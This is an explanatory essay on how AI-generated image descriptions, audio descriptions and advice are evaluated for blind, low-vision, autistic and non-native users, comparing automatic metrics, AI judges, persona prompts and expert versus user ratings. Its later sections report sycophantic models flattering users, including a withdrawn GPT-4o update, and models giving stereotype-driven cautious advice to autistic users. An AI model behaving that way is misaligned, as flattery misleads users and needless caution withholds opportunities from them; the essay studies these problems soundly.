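Developers who test new versions of a system every week can't hire raters each time, so they often have a program score the outputs. Some programs compare an output with texts that people wrote, others compare an image description with the image, and AI judges read the output and grade it. All of these methods depend at some stage on human judgments, which outsiders have often supplied.

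### Scoring a description against references

A reference-based metric measures how similar an output is to one or more references, which are texts that people wrote for the same input. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts shared words. Its simplest version, BLEU-1, takes the words in the output that also occur in the reference and divides their number by the length of the output. A repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it. If the output is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty:

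penalty = e^(1 − reference length / output length)

Suppose a crowdworker writes the reference "A white gazebo stands in a green park" for the photograph of the park. One system writes "A gazebo in a park." All five words occur in the reference, but the reference has eight words, so the penalty of e^(1 − 8/5) lowers the score from 1 to 0.55. Another system writes "A sculpture stands on a pedestal in front of a gazebo in a park." Only six of its 14 words count, so it scores 0.43. The shorter description scores higher, although a blind person reading the article about sculpture needs the longer one.

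If the crowdworker had read that article first, the reference might have been "A stone sculpture on a pedestal in a park." The shorter description would then score 0.36 and the longer one 0.57, so the ranking depends on what the reference writer thought was worth mentioning.

Other versions of BLEU also count matching sequences of up to four words. METEOR counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

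Outsiders also influence which metrics researchers trust. Researchers validate a metric by checking that its scores correlate with human ratings. If the raters are sighted, the best-performing metric is the one that best predicts sighted people's opinions. *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences* (Kapur and Kreiss, 2024) reports that researchers had repeatedly checked BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L against sighted people's judgments but never against those of blind and low-vision users.

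Kapur and Kreiss scored the 68 descriptions that both groups had rated in the image study, using METEOR, ROUGE-L and four versions of BLEU. The references were other crowdworkers' descriptions of the same image in the same article. All six scores correlated more strongly with sighted ratings than with BLV ratings. None correlated significantly with description length, although BLV raters had preferred longer descriptions. BLEU penalizes descriptions shorter than the references but gives no credit for extra length.

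The six results all come from the same 68 descriptions and the same raters, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. With so few descriptions, a metric's correlations with the two groups would have to differ by roughly 0.24 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The sighted averages may also contain less random error, because these were the descriptions that sighted people had rated most often, while exactly four BLV people rated each. That would explain only a small difference. Under the earlier assumptions about random error, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.41 with four raters and 0.43 with six.

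Kapur and Kreiss also pooled the references for each image across articles, as developers who ignore context would do. For the versions of BLEU that count sequences of three and four words, pooling lowered the correlation with BLV ratings and raised it with sighted ratings. A developer who validated the metric against sighted ratings could conclude that the pooled references were better.

### Scoring a description against the picture

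*CLIPScore*, introduced in *CLIPScore* (2021), needs no references. It uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and whose training brought the vectors of matching pictures and texts close together. The score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the highest possible score as 2.5.

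CLIPScore's formula does not include the article, so the gazebo description gets the same score in an article about gazebos as in one about sculpture. Kreiss and colleagues found that descriptions scored higher with the right image (0.73 on average) than with a random one (0.43). But among descriptions paired with the right image, the scores did not correlate significantly with either group's ratings.

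They then tried a version that includes the article:

score = description · context + description · (image − context)

Each term is a cosine because the formula scales every vector, including the difference in brackets, to length 1. If it didn't scale the difference, the context would cancel out. The first term is higher when the description is relevant to the article, and the second is higher when the description covers what the image adds to the article.

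| Correlation with ratings of overall quality | Original CLIPScore | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| BLV raters | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sighted raters, before seeing the image | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Sighted raters, after seeing the image | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Adding the article raised the metric's correlation with both groups' ratings, but the gap between the groups widened. The correlation with BLV raters was 0.06 lower than with sighted raters who had seen the image before the article was added, and 0.13 lower afterward. The metric's correlation of 0.20 with the BLV panel could also be chance in a sample of 68. If it is real, the metric and the panel would pick the same one of two descriptions 56% of the time. Sighted raters would match the panel's choice about 67% of the time, so they are still a much better stand-in.

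CLIP also processes only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words) of a text. CLIPScore therefore left out the end of the longest description in the study, which had about 90 words, and it leaves out far more of an article's opening paragraphs.

A metric can correlate with BLV ratings without measuring whether a description matches the image. Kreiss and colleagues tested SPURTS, which scores a text's style and ignores the image. Its scores correlated significantly with BLV ratings of overall quality but not with sighted ratings. However, SPURTS tends to give longer texts higher scores. Length alone explained 15.2% of the variation in BLV ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this only to 16.6%. A developer who relied on SPURTS could get high scores for long descriptions that don't match the image.

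CLIPScore does not distinguish between captions, which add to a picture the reader can see, and descriptions, which replace the picture. In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP further to give descriptions the higher score. The updated model's scores correlated with the judgments of blind and low-vision (BLV) people.

### Directions for getting around

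Descriptions that help people walk through a city are a harder test. In *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions*, An, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked with eight blind and low-vision participants, six of whom rated AI descriptions of streets and interiors. Each description answered a request for help getting around. The resulting dataset, Eye4B, has 98 rated descriptions.

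The table compares how well several metrics predicted general ratings of image captions and the BLV participants' overall ratings. The figures are Kendall correlations, where 100 means the metric and the raters ordered every pair the same way and 0 means no relation. PAC-S is similar to CLIPScore, and BLIP-S uses a different underlying model. An and colleagues trained Eye4B-S from the same kind of model, using what they learned from their participants.

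| Metric | General ratings (Flickr-Expert) | BLV ratings (Eye4B) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | −2.3 |
| CLIPScore with context | Not tested | −5.1 |
| PAC-S | 55.9 | −0.8 |
| BLIP-S | 57.1 | 10.1 |
| Eye4B-S | 51.7 | 10.3 |

With 98 descriptions, chance typically moves such a correlation by about 7 points, so even the two best results are not reliably above zero, and Eye4B-S's advantage of 0.2 over BLIP-S is meaningless. None of these metrics would be safe to use for choosing a navigation system.

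The results are weaker evidence that the metrics match sighted people's judgments. No sighted raters judged the same descriptions, so the metrics might have predicted their ratings just as badly. The texts were also much longer than ordinary captions, usually over 248 tokens. BLV participants who answered the same questions agreed with each other only 22% to 41% of the time, on average, so there was little shared preference to predict. One participant wanted distances in steps and another wanted them in metres. Those who had once seen colours found them helpful, while others considered them irrelevant.

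In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) built an AI judge for the same purpose, called VL-GUIDE-S. BLV participants helped establish what a good description needs, but 25 sighted people scored the test examples. The researchers acknowledge that sighted annotators "cannot authentically evaluate subjective BLV experience", so they replaced the question about fear with checks that sighted people could make by looking, such as whether the description left out a hazard or mentioned an object that wasn't there.

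GPT-4o mini scored the roughly 1,570 examples used to train VL-GUIDE-S on this task. The BLV participants had complained that GPT-4o mini often added generic warnings, such as to watch out for cars. If it also gives higher scores to other models' text for including such warnings, VL-GUIDE-S will have learned to do the same.

### AI judges of audio description

AI judges can match specialists fairly well. In *How Well Can VLMs Rate Audio Descriptions* (Do, Jung and colleagues, 2026), three accessibility consultants rated four audio descriptions of each of ten videos on seven criteria, including accuracy, timing and whether the narration should pause the video. Their consensus served as the correct answer. Four other people with some experience of accessibility work rated the same 40 descriptions, as did three AI models in eight configurations that differed in their prompts and video input.

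An AI configuration came closest to the consultants on six of the seven criteria, but the models had eight entries and the people had four. If all 12 had been equally good, a model would have come first on each criterion two times in three. If the criteria were also independent, models would have come first on at least six of the seven about 26% of the time. The study shows that these models, which are now old, could compete with people who had some relevant experience, but it is weak evidence that the models were better.

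The models' explanations were less useful than their scores. Two models' explanations referred to pauses in the dialogue where longer narration could have fitted, but the clips had no pauses. The human raters pointed to particular moments, such as a description of a character's stance that came slightly too early. A developer trying to fix the narration would learn more from the human raters, even where their scores were further from the consultants' than the models' scores were.

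Two blind professionals reviewed the criteria, but the reference ratings came from consultants, not blind and low-vision (BLV) viewers. An AI judge that matched the consultants perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes they made about what viewers want.

Psychias and Gao (2026) tested both kinds of agreement in *AD4EDU*, using descriptions of university lectures. They compiled a standard of 45 rules from professional guidelines and their own additions. They then made 250 pairs of descriptions in which one version followed the rules and the other broke one of them. An AI judge with the rules in its prompt picked the compliant version in 88.3% of the pairs it decided. Four BLV raters also judged these pairs and 150 others.

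Descriptions that met the standard did not necessarily match the BLV raters' preferences, especially on length. A judge that finds broken rules well may therefore not predict what users like. The test may have exaggerated the conflict over length, though. The length rule exists because narration has to fit into the lecturer's pauses, and the median pause was half a second. The raters heard each description on its own, so a long one never made them miss part of a lecture.

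### AI judges and non-native writing

AI judges also share some of native speakers' reactions to language. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, used emails by learners of Japanese, such as requests for a recommendation letter, and native speakers' rewrites of them. Each of 1,536 native Japanese raters read one email and rated its writer on five-point scales. Six AI models rated both versions of 145 emails. Neither the raters nor the models were told who had written the emails.

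The native raters scored the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for status (such as intelligence and competence) and 0.49 lower for solidarity (such as warmth and trustworthiness). All six models also rated the learners lower on all three, usually by a smaller margin. GPT-5.4's gap was smaller than the native raters' for fluency (0.95) but slightly larger for status (0.62). No model's solidarity gap exceeded 0.38.

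The models' explanations mentioned the writer's competence in at most 11% of cases, so someone checking them for prejudice could easily miss the status gap. The models also rated learners differently depending on their first language, while the human ratings showed no statistically significant difference. Part of that contrast may be statistical, because with only a few noisy human raters, a difference has to be larger for a test to detect it.

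These results do not show that the native readers misjudged anything, since someone who receives an email can fairly call it unclear. But when an AI judge rates text meant for learners, it may reject a version that learners find easier if it reacts to unidiomatic phrasing as native speakers do. Orita and colleagues did not test this. The most direct test would compare an AI judge's choices with learners' comprehension scores.

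### Telling a model to answer as a member of the group

Developers can add a line to the prompt that tells an AI judge to answer as a woman, a Black reader or someone with a high-school education. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 openly available models this way, asking them to rate how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were. It scored, from 0 to 1, how similar each model's predicted spread of ratings was to the actual spread among real members of the group.

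When given no demographic profile, the models rated most like White and college-educated raters. Telling the instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are) to answer as Black raters reduced their similarity to Black raters by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. On a five-point scale, a reduction of 0.074 equals moving 30% of the predicted ratings one point further from the real ones. The profile for Black women reduced similarity even more, by 0.087. Profiles for White people and for men improved it slightly on average.

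The models seem to have exaggerated or invented differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the profile for Black raters raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile for women raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

Profiles can also appear to work when they don't. The models had rated the emails as less polite than people did, and almost any profile raised their scores, so profiles generally brought the models closer to people's politeness ratings. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group differed from the average. A developer who measured only the improvement would wrongly conclude that the model had learned the group's view.

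Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, offer an explanation for such errors. Outsiders as well as members write about a group, so a model trained on their texts may learn what outsiders think of it. In support of this, studies with 3,200 participants, four models and 16 identities found that the models' answers were more like outsiders' views of a group than its members' views of themselves.

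Some evaluations have the model act as the user throughout a conversation. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who asked an AI agent to complete tasks. It concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human users.

An AI judge may also sound like a user without judging as that user would. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, found that models told to speak like English learners reproduced patterns typical of particular first languages, such as how Japanese speakers handle tenses. Such a model may imitate a learner's grammar but still understand every phrase that would confuse the learner.

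The best results so far come from asking models about a group instead of telling them to answer as members of it. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), models estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. At least 50 members of each group had already said whether they found each comment toxic. A single estimate from a model was closer to the true percentage than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's judgments, the model's estimate was about as accurate as averaging three to five women's own answers about whether they found the comment toxic.

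That is useful when a developer has almost no access to the group, but it is not very precise. If a group is evenly split on a comment, the percentage from four members is typically off by 25 points, compared with 7 points for fifty members. Asking the models to reason before answering could make their estimates worse, apparently because they began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

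A model can also make a good estimate from what most people find toxic alone. Amin and colleagues therefore ran a separate test of how well models and people could predict the differences between groups, and found conditions in which people kept an advantage. The researchers also expect models to do worse for rare or very specific groups, because the training data contains little about them or describes them through stereotypes. Deaf-blind readers and children with aphasia are likely examples, and a developer would need some real ratings from these groups to measure the model's error.

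## When users and outside experts disagree, whose judgment should count?

Developers who collect ratings from both users and outside experts have to decide what to do when the two conflict. *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes such a conflict over workplace advice. In the study, 11 autistic adults put questions about their own jobs to two chatbots, Paprika and Pepper. Paprika ran on GPT-4. Pepper was a graduate student with three years' work experience, who had prepared by asking a practitioner how to support a neurodivergent colleague. The researchers said that both were automated so that participants would feel free to criticise.

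Each participant talked to Paprika and Pepper twice, for up to ten minutes at a time, and rated every conversation on seven-point scales.

| Question | GPT-4 | Student |
|---|---|---|
| How helpful were the responses? | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| How well did the chatbot understand you? | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Would you use it in future? | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| How dependable is it? | 5.55 | 4.40 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 overall. For the first six participants, its answers were longer than the student's and came slightly faster. The researchers removed most of that advantage for the last five, but GPT-4's lead in helpfulness was larger in that group (2.2 points versus 1.0), so length and speed probably don't explain the preference.

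A counsellor and job coach who runs a training programme for autistic students then spent two and a half hours going through the transcripts. She thought that much of GPT-4's advice resembled her own, and called a suggestion to keep written records of a dispute with a supervisor "great, actually, perfect". But she also found advice that could confuse or harm the person following it:

- GPT-4 told one participant to be approachable, without explaining how. To most people this means things like eye contact, which many autistic people find hard.
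- It encouraged someone to embrace their unique qualities at work, although showing those qualities has caused trouble for many autistic people.
- It told a veterinary assistant always to put the patient's well-being and satisfaction first, which could push her to overwork.
- It explained how to ask a supervisor for accommodations (adjustments to the job) as if the supervisor would agree, and gave no plan for a refusal.

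Four participants had doubts too, worrying that GPT-4 made assumptions about their situation. The student asked follow-up questions more often, which might have avoided this, but seven participants found the extra exchanges off-putting.

The users and the coach partly judged different things. Nine participants praised GPT-4's clear formatting, seven its speed and six its privacy, while the coach focused on what the advice would lead someone to do. Both could be right, since a clear, quick and private answer can still leave a worker unprepared when her supervisor says no. Neither side knew how the advice worked out, because the researchers did not follow up with participants at work.

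### What the dispute is about

Jang and colleagues ask whether assistive AI should serve "the interests of the disabled individual or the normative social good". They connect the question to two views of disability. Under the medical model, disability is for the individual to manage, usually with professional help, which would favour a chatbot that resembles a coach. The social model attributes disability to barriers in society, such as managers who think less of an employee for wanting clear instructions. They also discuss standpoint theory, which comes from feminist thought and gives priority to the person's own experience and aims.

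This choice between the individual and society doesn't fit the case well. The coach complained that GPT-4's advice was too neurotypical (suited to people who are not autistic) and sometimes too favourable to employers, but the users preferred it. Both sides wanted what was good for the worker but disagreed about whether the advice would achieve it, so a developer needs to know which side can better judge that.

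One answer is that users should have the final say, because they know their needs and have to live with the results. Another is that experts must check whatever users cannot. A third is that developers should find out what happens to people who use the output, and let that decide instead of either group's opinion.

### What users know

Five of the 11 participants said they had nobody to turn to for help with workplace communication. One had stopped asking her husband because his reactions had been hurtful. People in this position know better than any coach how valuable it is to be able to ask a question in private. They compare the chatbot with the help they can actually get, while the coach compared it with the advice she would give in her practice.

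Suppose a worker solves 60% of her problems with a coach's advice, 40% with a chatbot's and 20% by herself. If she can reach a coach for only one problem in ten and handles the rest alone, she solves 24% overall. Using the chatbot for the other nine raises this to 42%, even though the coach is right that the chatbot gives worse advice than a coach does. But if the chatbot misleads her so often that she solves only 10% of problems with it, her overall rate falls to 15%, and she would do better without it. The coach's objections matter most if the chatbot's advice is worse than none, and the study did not test whether it is.

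Users are also less gullible than some people in this debate suggest. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT and autism. They found praise, but also autistic users warning each other that ChatGPT tends to agree with people and is a poor way to diagnose autism. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

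These are good grounds for letting users decide whether they want such a chatbot and how it should talk to them, but weaker grounds for trusting their opinion of its advice. Someone who asks how to approach a supervisor isn't sure how to do it, and she would have less need to ask if she could reliably recognise a good answer.

### What users cannot check

Blind people who use AI to read labels or describe scenes have a more obvious version of this problem. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 such people, 25 of them totally blind, about how they detect errors. Participants caught many errors from context. When an app read a web address as ending in "dot corn", one participant knew it meant "dot com". Another app suggested a package held ice pops, but its owner could feel that it was corn on the cob.

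Other errors sound reasonable, so a listener has no reason to suspect them. One participant's app gave October 1st as the due date for some paperwork because it had misread "10/01", which meant January 10th. Users can also doubt an app that is right. One teacher doubted an app's description of a vending machine in the staff room, but a colleague confirmed that the machine was there.

A blind person's rating of accuracy depends on what she can check by touch, from memory or with someone else's help. Participants avoided tasks with a high risk of errors they couldn't detect, such as looking for stains on clothes. A survey that asked only about the tasks they still use AI for could show high satisfaction partly because they had stopped using it for the others.

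People can also overlook a barrier that keeps information from them. Aizpurua, Arrue and colleagues (2014), in *Are Users the Gold Standard for Accessibility Evaluation?*, asked 11 legally blind people to use four restaurant websites. For two sites, their ratings matched expert evaluations. But most participants thought a site with serious violations of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines was very accessible, and some did not recognise that another site was highly accessible. Users of intermediate skill tended to blame themselves for problems. Beginners often misidentified the cause. One tried to fix a fault in Adobe Flash, an old format for web animation, by ejecting a USB flash drive.

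Aizpurua, Harper and Vigo (2016), in *Exploring the Relationship between Web Accessibility and User Experience*, give more detail on what appear to be the same participants and sites. One site met 52% of the criteria checked on its homepage, and its seven menu links were all called "image". Every participant complained that it was tedious or unsatisfactory. The worst site met only 36% and had Flash content that screen readers could not reach, but only one participant made similar complaints. A possible reason is that users can hear seven identical links but may never notice content that their screen reader skips.

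Some faults appear only across many conversations, so no individual user can see them. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, all now old, on everyday dilemmas linked to 12 stereotypes of autistic people. It collected 345,000 answers to prompts in which the user either mentioned being autistic or didn't. When users asked whether to accept a social invitation, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining in 15.5% of answers if they didn't mention being autistic and 74.4% if they did.

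At those rates, mentioning autism accounts for about four in five of the recommendations to decline. An autistic user who is told to decline cannot tell whether she would have got the same advice if she hadn't mentioned autism. She might find the advice thoughtful and rate it highly.

Wohn and colleagues saw something like this when they interviewed 11 autistic adults. Many assumed from charts of the results that the models had been condescending. Some softened their judgment after reading a model's explanation for one of its answers, because the explanation mentioned the autistic person's comfort. A considerate explanation can make a recommendation more acceptable without making it better. Still, the audit does not show that the advice to decline was wrong, since some of the imagined users were exhausted after a long day.

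### Answers that agree with the user

People may also rate an answer highly because it takes their side. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those whose model affirmed what they had done rated its answers 9% higher for quality than those whose model was less agreeable. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In a later version of the research, participants considered both kinds of model equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

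This is strong evidence that agreement raises ratings, but weaker evidence that it hurt these participants. Nobody established who was at fault in their conflicts, and a wronged person may have good reason not to apologise. The participants were also not selected for being autistic. In the workplace study, four people liked GPT-4's friendly tone, and one of them called it "awfully earnest". They may also have liked its optimism about supervisors, but we cannot tell from the study how much either affected the ratings.

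OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which the company followed users' ratings over its testers' doubts. A small group of users tried an update to GPT-4o before its release and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company believes that using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training contributed to the problem.

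The testers were right to be uneasy, although they had not explicitly identified flattery as the fault. They were OpenAI's own model designers, not psychologists. OpenAI wrote about this update because it went wrong, so the case does not show how often testers have doubts about a model that turns out to be fine. Readers would need to know that to judge how far to trust such hunches.

### What experts miss

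Experts can apply the wrong standard. Jang and colleagues argue that coaching tends to involve some pressure to conform, because clients have to keep jobs in workplaces as they are. If coaches chose the best answers for a model's training data, the model might learn to recommend eye contact and small talk to people who find both exhausting. The coach in this study was aware of this risk, but other coaches may not be.

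She could also judge only what was in the transcripts. Reading them later, she had no reason to care whether an answer took ten seconds or three minutes, or whether the worker could ask without a colleague finding out. She did recognise that workers badly need help in the moment, which a developer would have missed by asking her only to score the advice.

A single expert's verdict may also be personal. The coach considered the student's answers satisfactory without reservation, but the student had apparently consulted her before the study, so she may have been approving a version of her own advice. Other experts have judged AI more favorably. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI models' advice on well-being above the most popular Reddit replies, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. The questions and the people asking them were different, so these results do not contradict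 the coach's judgment, but they are a reason to consult more than one expert.

Written standards reduce the influence of personal opinion but can omit what matters to users. Aizpurua and colleagues cite a finding that web accessibility guidelines cover only about half of the problems blind people encounter, so when blind users report a problem on a site that meets the guidelines, they may be right. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the guidelines, has recommended involving users in evaluations since at least 2005. However, its 2014 evaluation method does not require this, according to *User participation in digital accessibility evaluations*.

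The case for expert checks is strongest when the expert can point to something specific that the user could not have noticed. A cardiologist might object that a summary for parents omits a change of medication, or a coach might object that advice for a worker includes no plan for a refusal. The worker can understand the coach's objection and decide whether it matters to her. If the coach says only that the advice is poor, she has nothing to assess, and a developer who acts on that verdict replaces her judgment with the coach's.

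### Letting outcomes decide

The users and the coach were both predicting what would happen if someone followed the advice, and a developer could check such predictions. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues did this with 2,302 people in the UK (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice.

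The advice also looked safe by expert standards. Clinicians, career coaches and counsellors had graded examples to train an automatic check for harm, and the researchers found that only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful. But even with willing users and a good safety record, people who had received personal advice ended up with no better well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

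The comparison is strict because the control group also talked to an AI model, and 59.5% of them reported following some of its advice. A general measure of well-being could also miss a practical success, such as getting a quieter desk. Still, the study shows why approval and benefit should be measured separately. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found a similar gap when it compared AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. Relationship-seeking AI improved users' mood slightly more in the moment, but the advantage faded over repeated sessions, and users' psychosocial health did not improve.

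To apply this test to the workplace chatbot, researchers would have to decide what counts as a good outcome. Suppose a worker follows advice to smile more and join group discussions, and she gets a promotion but comes home exhausted every night. The advice would look successful in a study of careers but not in a study of fatigue. One person quoted by Ma and colleagues got good results by running emails through ChatGPT, then found it impossible to send one without it. The user called this the "ultimate masking" (masking means hiding autistic traits to fit in). Whether the better emails were worth it depends on what the user wants, so no measurement can settle it, and users should at least help to choose the outcomes.

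Small outcome studies also miss rare harms. If a chatbot's advice gets one worker in a hundred into serious trouble, a study that followed 11 workers would include no such case about 90% of the time. It would need about 300 workers to have a 95% chance of including at least one. By the time a study that large ended, the developer would probably have replaced the model. A coach who reads the advice beforehand can notice within minutes that it lacks a plan for a refusal, even if she can't say how often that will matter.

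### When users disagree with each other

Giving users the final say is simplest when each person decides for herself, as when a worker hears the coach's warning and still wants the chatbot. But developers usually collect ratings from a few users and apply the results to everyone. An autistic rater who judges whether an answer would suit other autistic people is labeling as a third party.

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4, but this doesn't show what autistic workers in general prefer. Even if the participants had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true preference for GPT-4 among anywhere from about half to well over 90% of autistic workers. The sample was not random. Nine of the 11 were women, nine had at least a bachelor's degree, and none identified as nonverbal. The recruitment material also mentioned chatbots similar to ChatGPT, which may have attracted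 people already curious about them. Two of the 11 were reluctant to use GPT-4 for many of their own difficulties, partly because they wanted to be sure they were expressing themselves in their own voice.

Wohn and colleagues found sharper disagreement over the cautious advice that models gave to autistic users. One answer discouraged the user from asking someone out. One interviewee was furious and said such advice could do real damage, but another thought it made some sense. One appreciated caution as protection against burnout, while another said of the models' advice, "It's not helping you be you." Some interviewees found caution helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

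If most autistic raters preferred caution, a model trained on the majority's choices would also hold back those who wanted encouragement.

Despite their criticisms, most of the interviewees said they would tell a model they were autistic when asking for this kind of advice. Several preferred to describe particular traits or needs instead of just giving the label, and one suggested asking each question with and without the label and comparing the answers. Wohn and colleagues propose a control that lets users choose how far the advice should favour safety over new opportunities, so that developers wouldn't have to pick one group's preference for everyone. But they acknowledge that this leaves the choice to people who may be asking for help because they don't know which they need.

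## Which evaluation designs correct for the mismatch?

Sighted people can check an image description against the picture, and blind readers know what they need from it, so an evaluation can ask each group only the questions it can answer.

### Dividing the questions

In *Sightation Counts*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) divided the questions this way for descriptions of school science diagrams. Two AI models described each of about 5,000 diagrams twice, once directly and once with a guide of questions and answers that a model had first written about the diagram.

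Thirty sighted people judged the descriptions of 1,000 diagrams, usually three people per diagram. They rated how accurate, complete and concise each description was, and how many perspectives on the diagram it covered. They also chose the better of each model's two descriptions and the most valuable sentence in every description. Eight BLV teachers from schools for visually impaired children later judged pairs of descriptions from the text alone. They rated how useful each would be as a summary and for answering multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Nine sighted teachers from such schools also rated pairs, including on how useful each description would be to BLV people.

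Kang and colleagues then trained smaller models on the sighted annotators' judgments. According to the paper's introduction, this raised the blind and low-vision group's usefulness ratings of a 2-billion-parameter model by an average of 1.67 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the group would rate a description from the trained model above one from the untrained model 88% of the time.

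The detailed results show a much smaller gain. With both the training and the guide, the model's descriptions scored 0.39 standard deviations higher as summaries, 0.18 lower for multiple-choice questions and 0.76 higher for open-ended ones. The average gain is 0.32, which corresponds to winning 59% of the time. No usefulness gain in the detailed results is larger than 1.01.

The sighted and BLV teachers disagreed about whether a small trained model could beat a larger untrained one. The BLV figures in the table are averages of their three usefulness ratings.

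| Larger untrained model against smaller trained model | Sighted teachers | BLV teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 72 billion against 7 billion parameters | 3.35 against 2.98 | 3.78 against 4.43 |
| 7 billion against 2 billion parameters | 4.65 against 4.28 | 4.20 against 4.35 |

The sighted teachers rated the larger model more useful both times, and an AI judge also scored it higher. A developer who relied on either would have chosen a model that costs more to run and that the BLV teachers found less useful. The two groups of teachers agreed on the more useful set of descriptions in three of five other comparisons, often by small margins.

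Each teacher received 40 diagrams, and each average seems to come from about 40 ratings. Each comparison may therefore be between only one sighted teacher and one BLV teacher, who could disagree for reasons unrelated to sight.

The study also divided the questions only when it evaluated the trained models. For training, it used about 16,000 preference pairs, all based on sighted annotators' judgments. About 10,000 of these pair a description missing its "best" sentence with one missing some other sentence, so they teach the model to keep what sighted people valued. The annotators' instructions said that the project was for visually impaired people but that this stage would assess how well AI models served sighted users. The annotators therefore didn't have to imagine a blind reader's needs, which people tend to do badly, but the training data included no labels from visually impaired people.

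Sighted annotators' ratings could mislead a developer about whether the guide helps. For GPT-4o mini, the sighted annotators rated guided descriptions less complete than direct ones (4.03 against 4.37) and slightly worse on average. The BLV teachers rated the guided descriptions more useful for all three purposes.

Three of the BLV teachers separately stressed that descriptions should be short, although BLV raters in the image study preferred longer ones. These findings are compatible because descriptions in this dataset average 188 words, about twice the length of the longest one in the image study, and readers who want more than 15 words may still not want 200.

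BLV teachers are better proxies for blind pupils than sighted crowdworkers are, but they are still imperfect. They already understand the science, and most have taught for around 20 years. A pupil who has recently lost her sight may need something explained that a teacher finds obvious. When teachers rate how well a description would help with multiple-choice questions, they are predicting how pupils would perform, and the study did not check those predictions.

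Money was probably not the main obstacle to using more BLV raters. Each sighted annotator earned about $80 for up to 400 descriptions, or 20 cents a description. Each BLV teacher earned $80 to $160, or roughly $1 a description. The eight BLV teachers cost at most $1,280 in total, compared with about $2,400 for the 30 sighted annotators. One planned comparison had no BLV ratings, which Kang and colleagues attribute to limited recruiting.

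### Judging in pairs

Sighted and blind people can also judge a description together. Muehlbradt and Kane (2022), in *What's in an ALT Tag?*, asked six blind people to each bring a sighted friend, roommate or spouse. Each pair had 45 minutes to caption up to 15 photographs of outfits, buildings and a trip to Ireland. Typically, the sighted partner described the photograph, the blind partner asked questions about it, and then they agreed on a caption.

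The pairs wrote 72 captions, spending about three minutes on each, and the blind partners asked 198 questions. More than a third were about attributes such as colour, shape and size. Others were about the picture's composition, what people were doing, or whether something was beautiful.

Sighted partners learned from these questions. After one blind participant asked about the colour of someone's clothes, his partner began to include colours in her descriptions of later photographs. Another sighted partner stopped describing the texture of clothes after her husband left it out of the captions he dictated. Neither partner could have learned from a score of 3 out of 5 which details to add or leave out.

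This design is slow. Twelve people spent about two hours each on a total of 72 captions, or about 20 minutes of participants' time per caption, although the sessions also included a second task and an interview. In the second task, the pairs tried to halve the length of their captions, and the sighted partners were more reluctant than the blind ones to remove anything.

Sighted partners also produced more of the text (69%), partly because the shared document worked badly with screen readers. The software announced every change the other person made, and text moved while the blind partner was trying to edit it. Four of the six blind participants dictated their text.

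Muehlbradt and Kane do not claim that the resulting captions are better than others, because they had no reliable way to measure quality. The partners also knew each other well, so they could use references that a stranger would not understand, such as a friend's blouse at a wedding.

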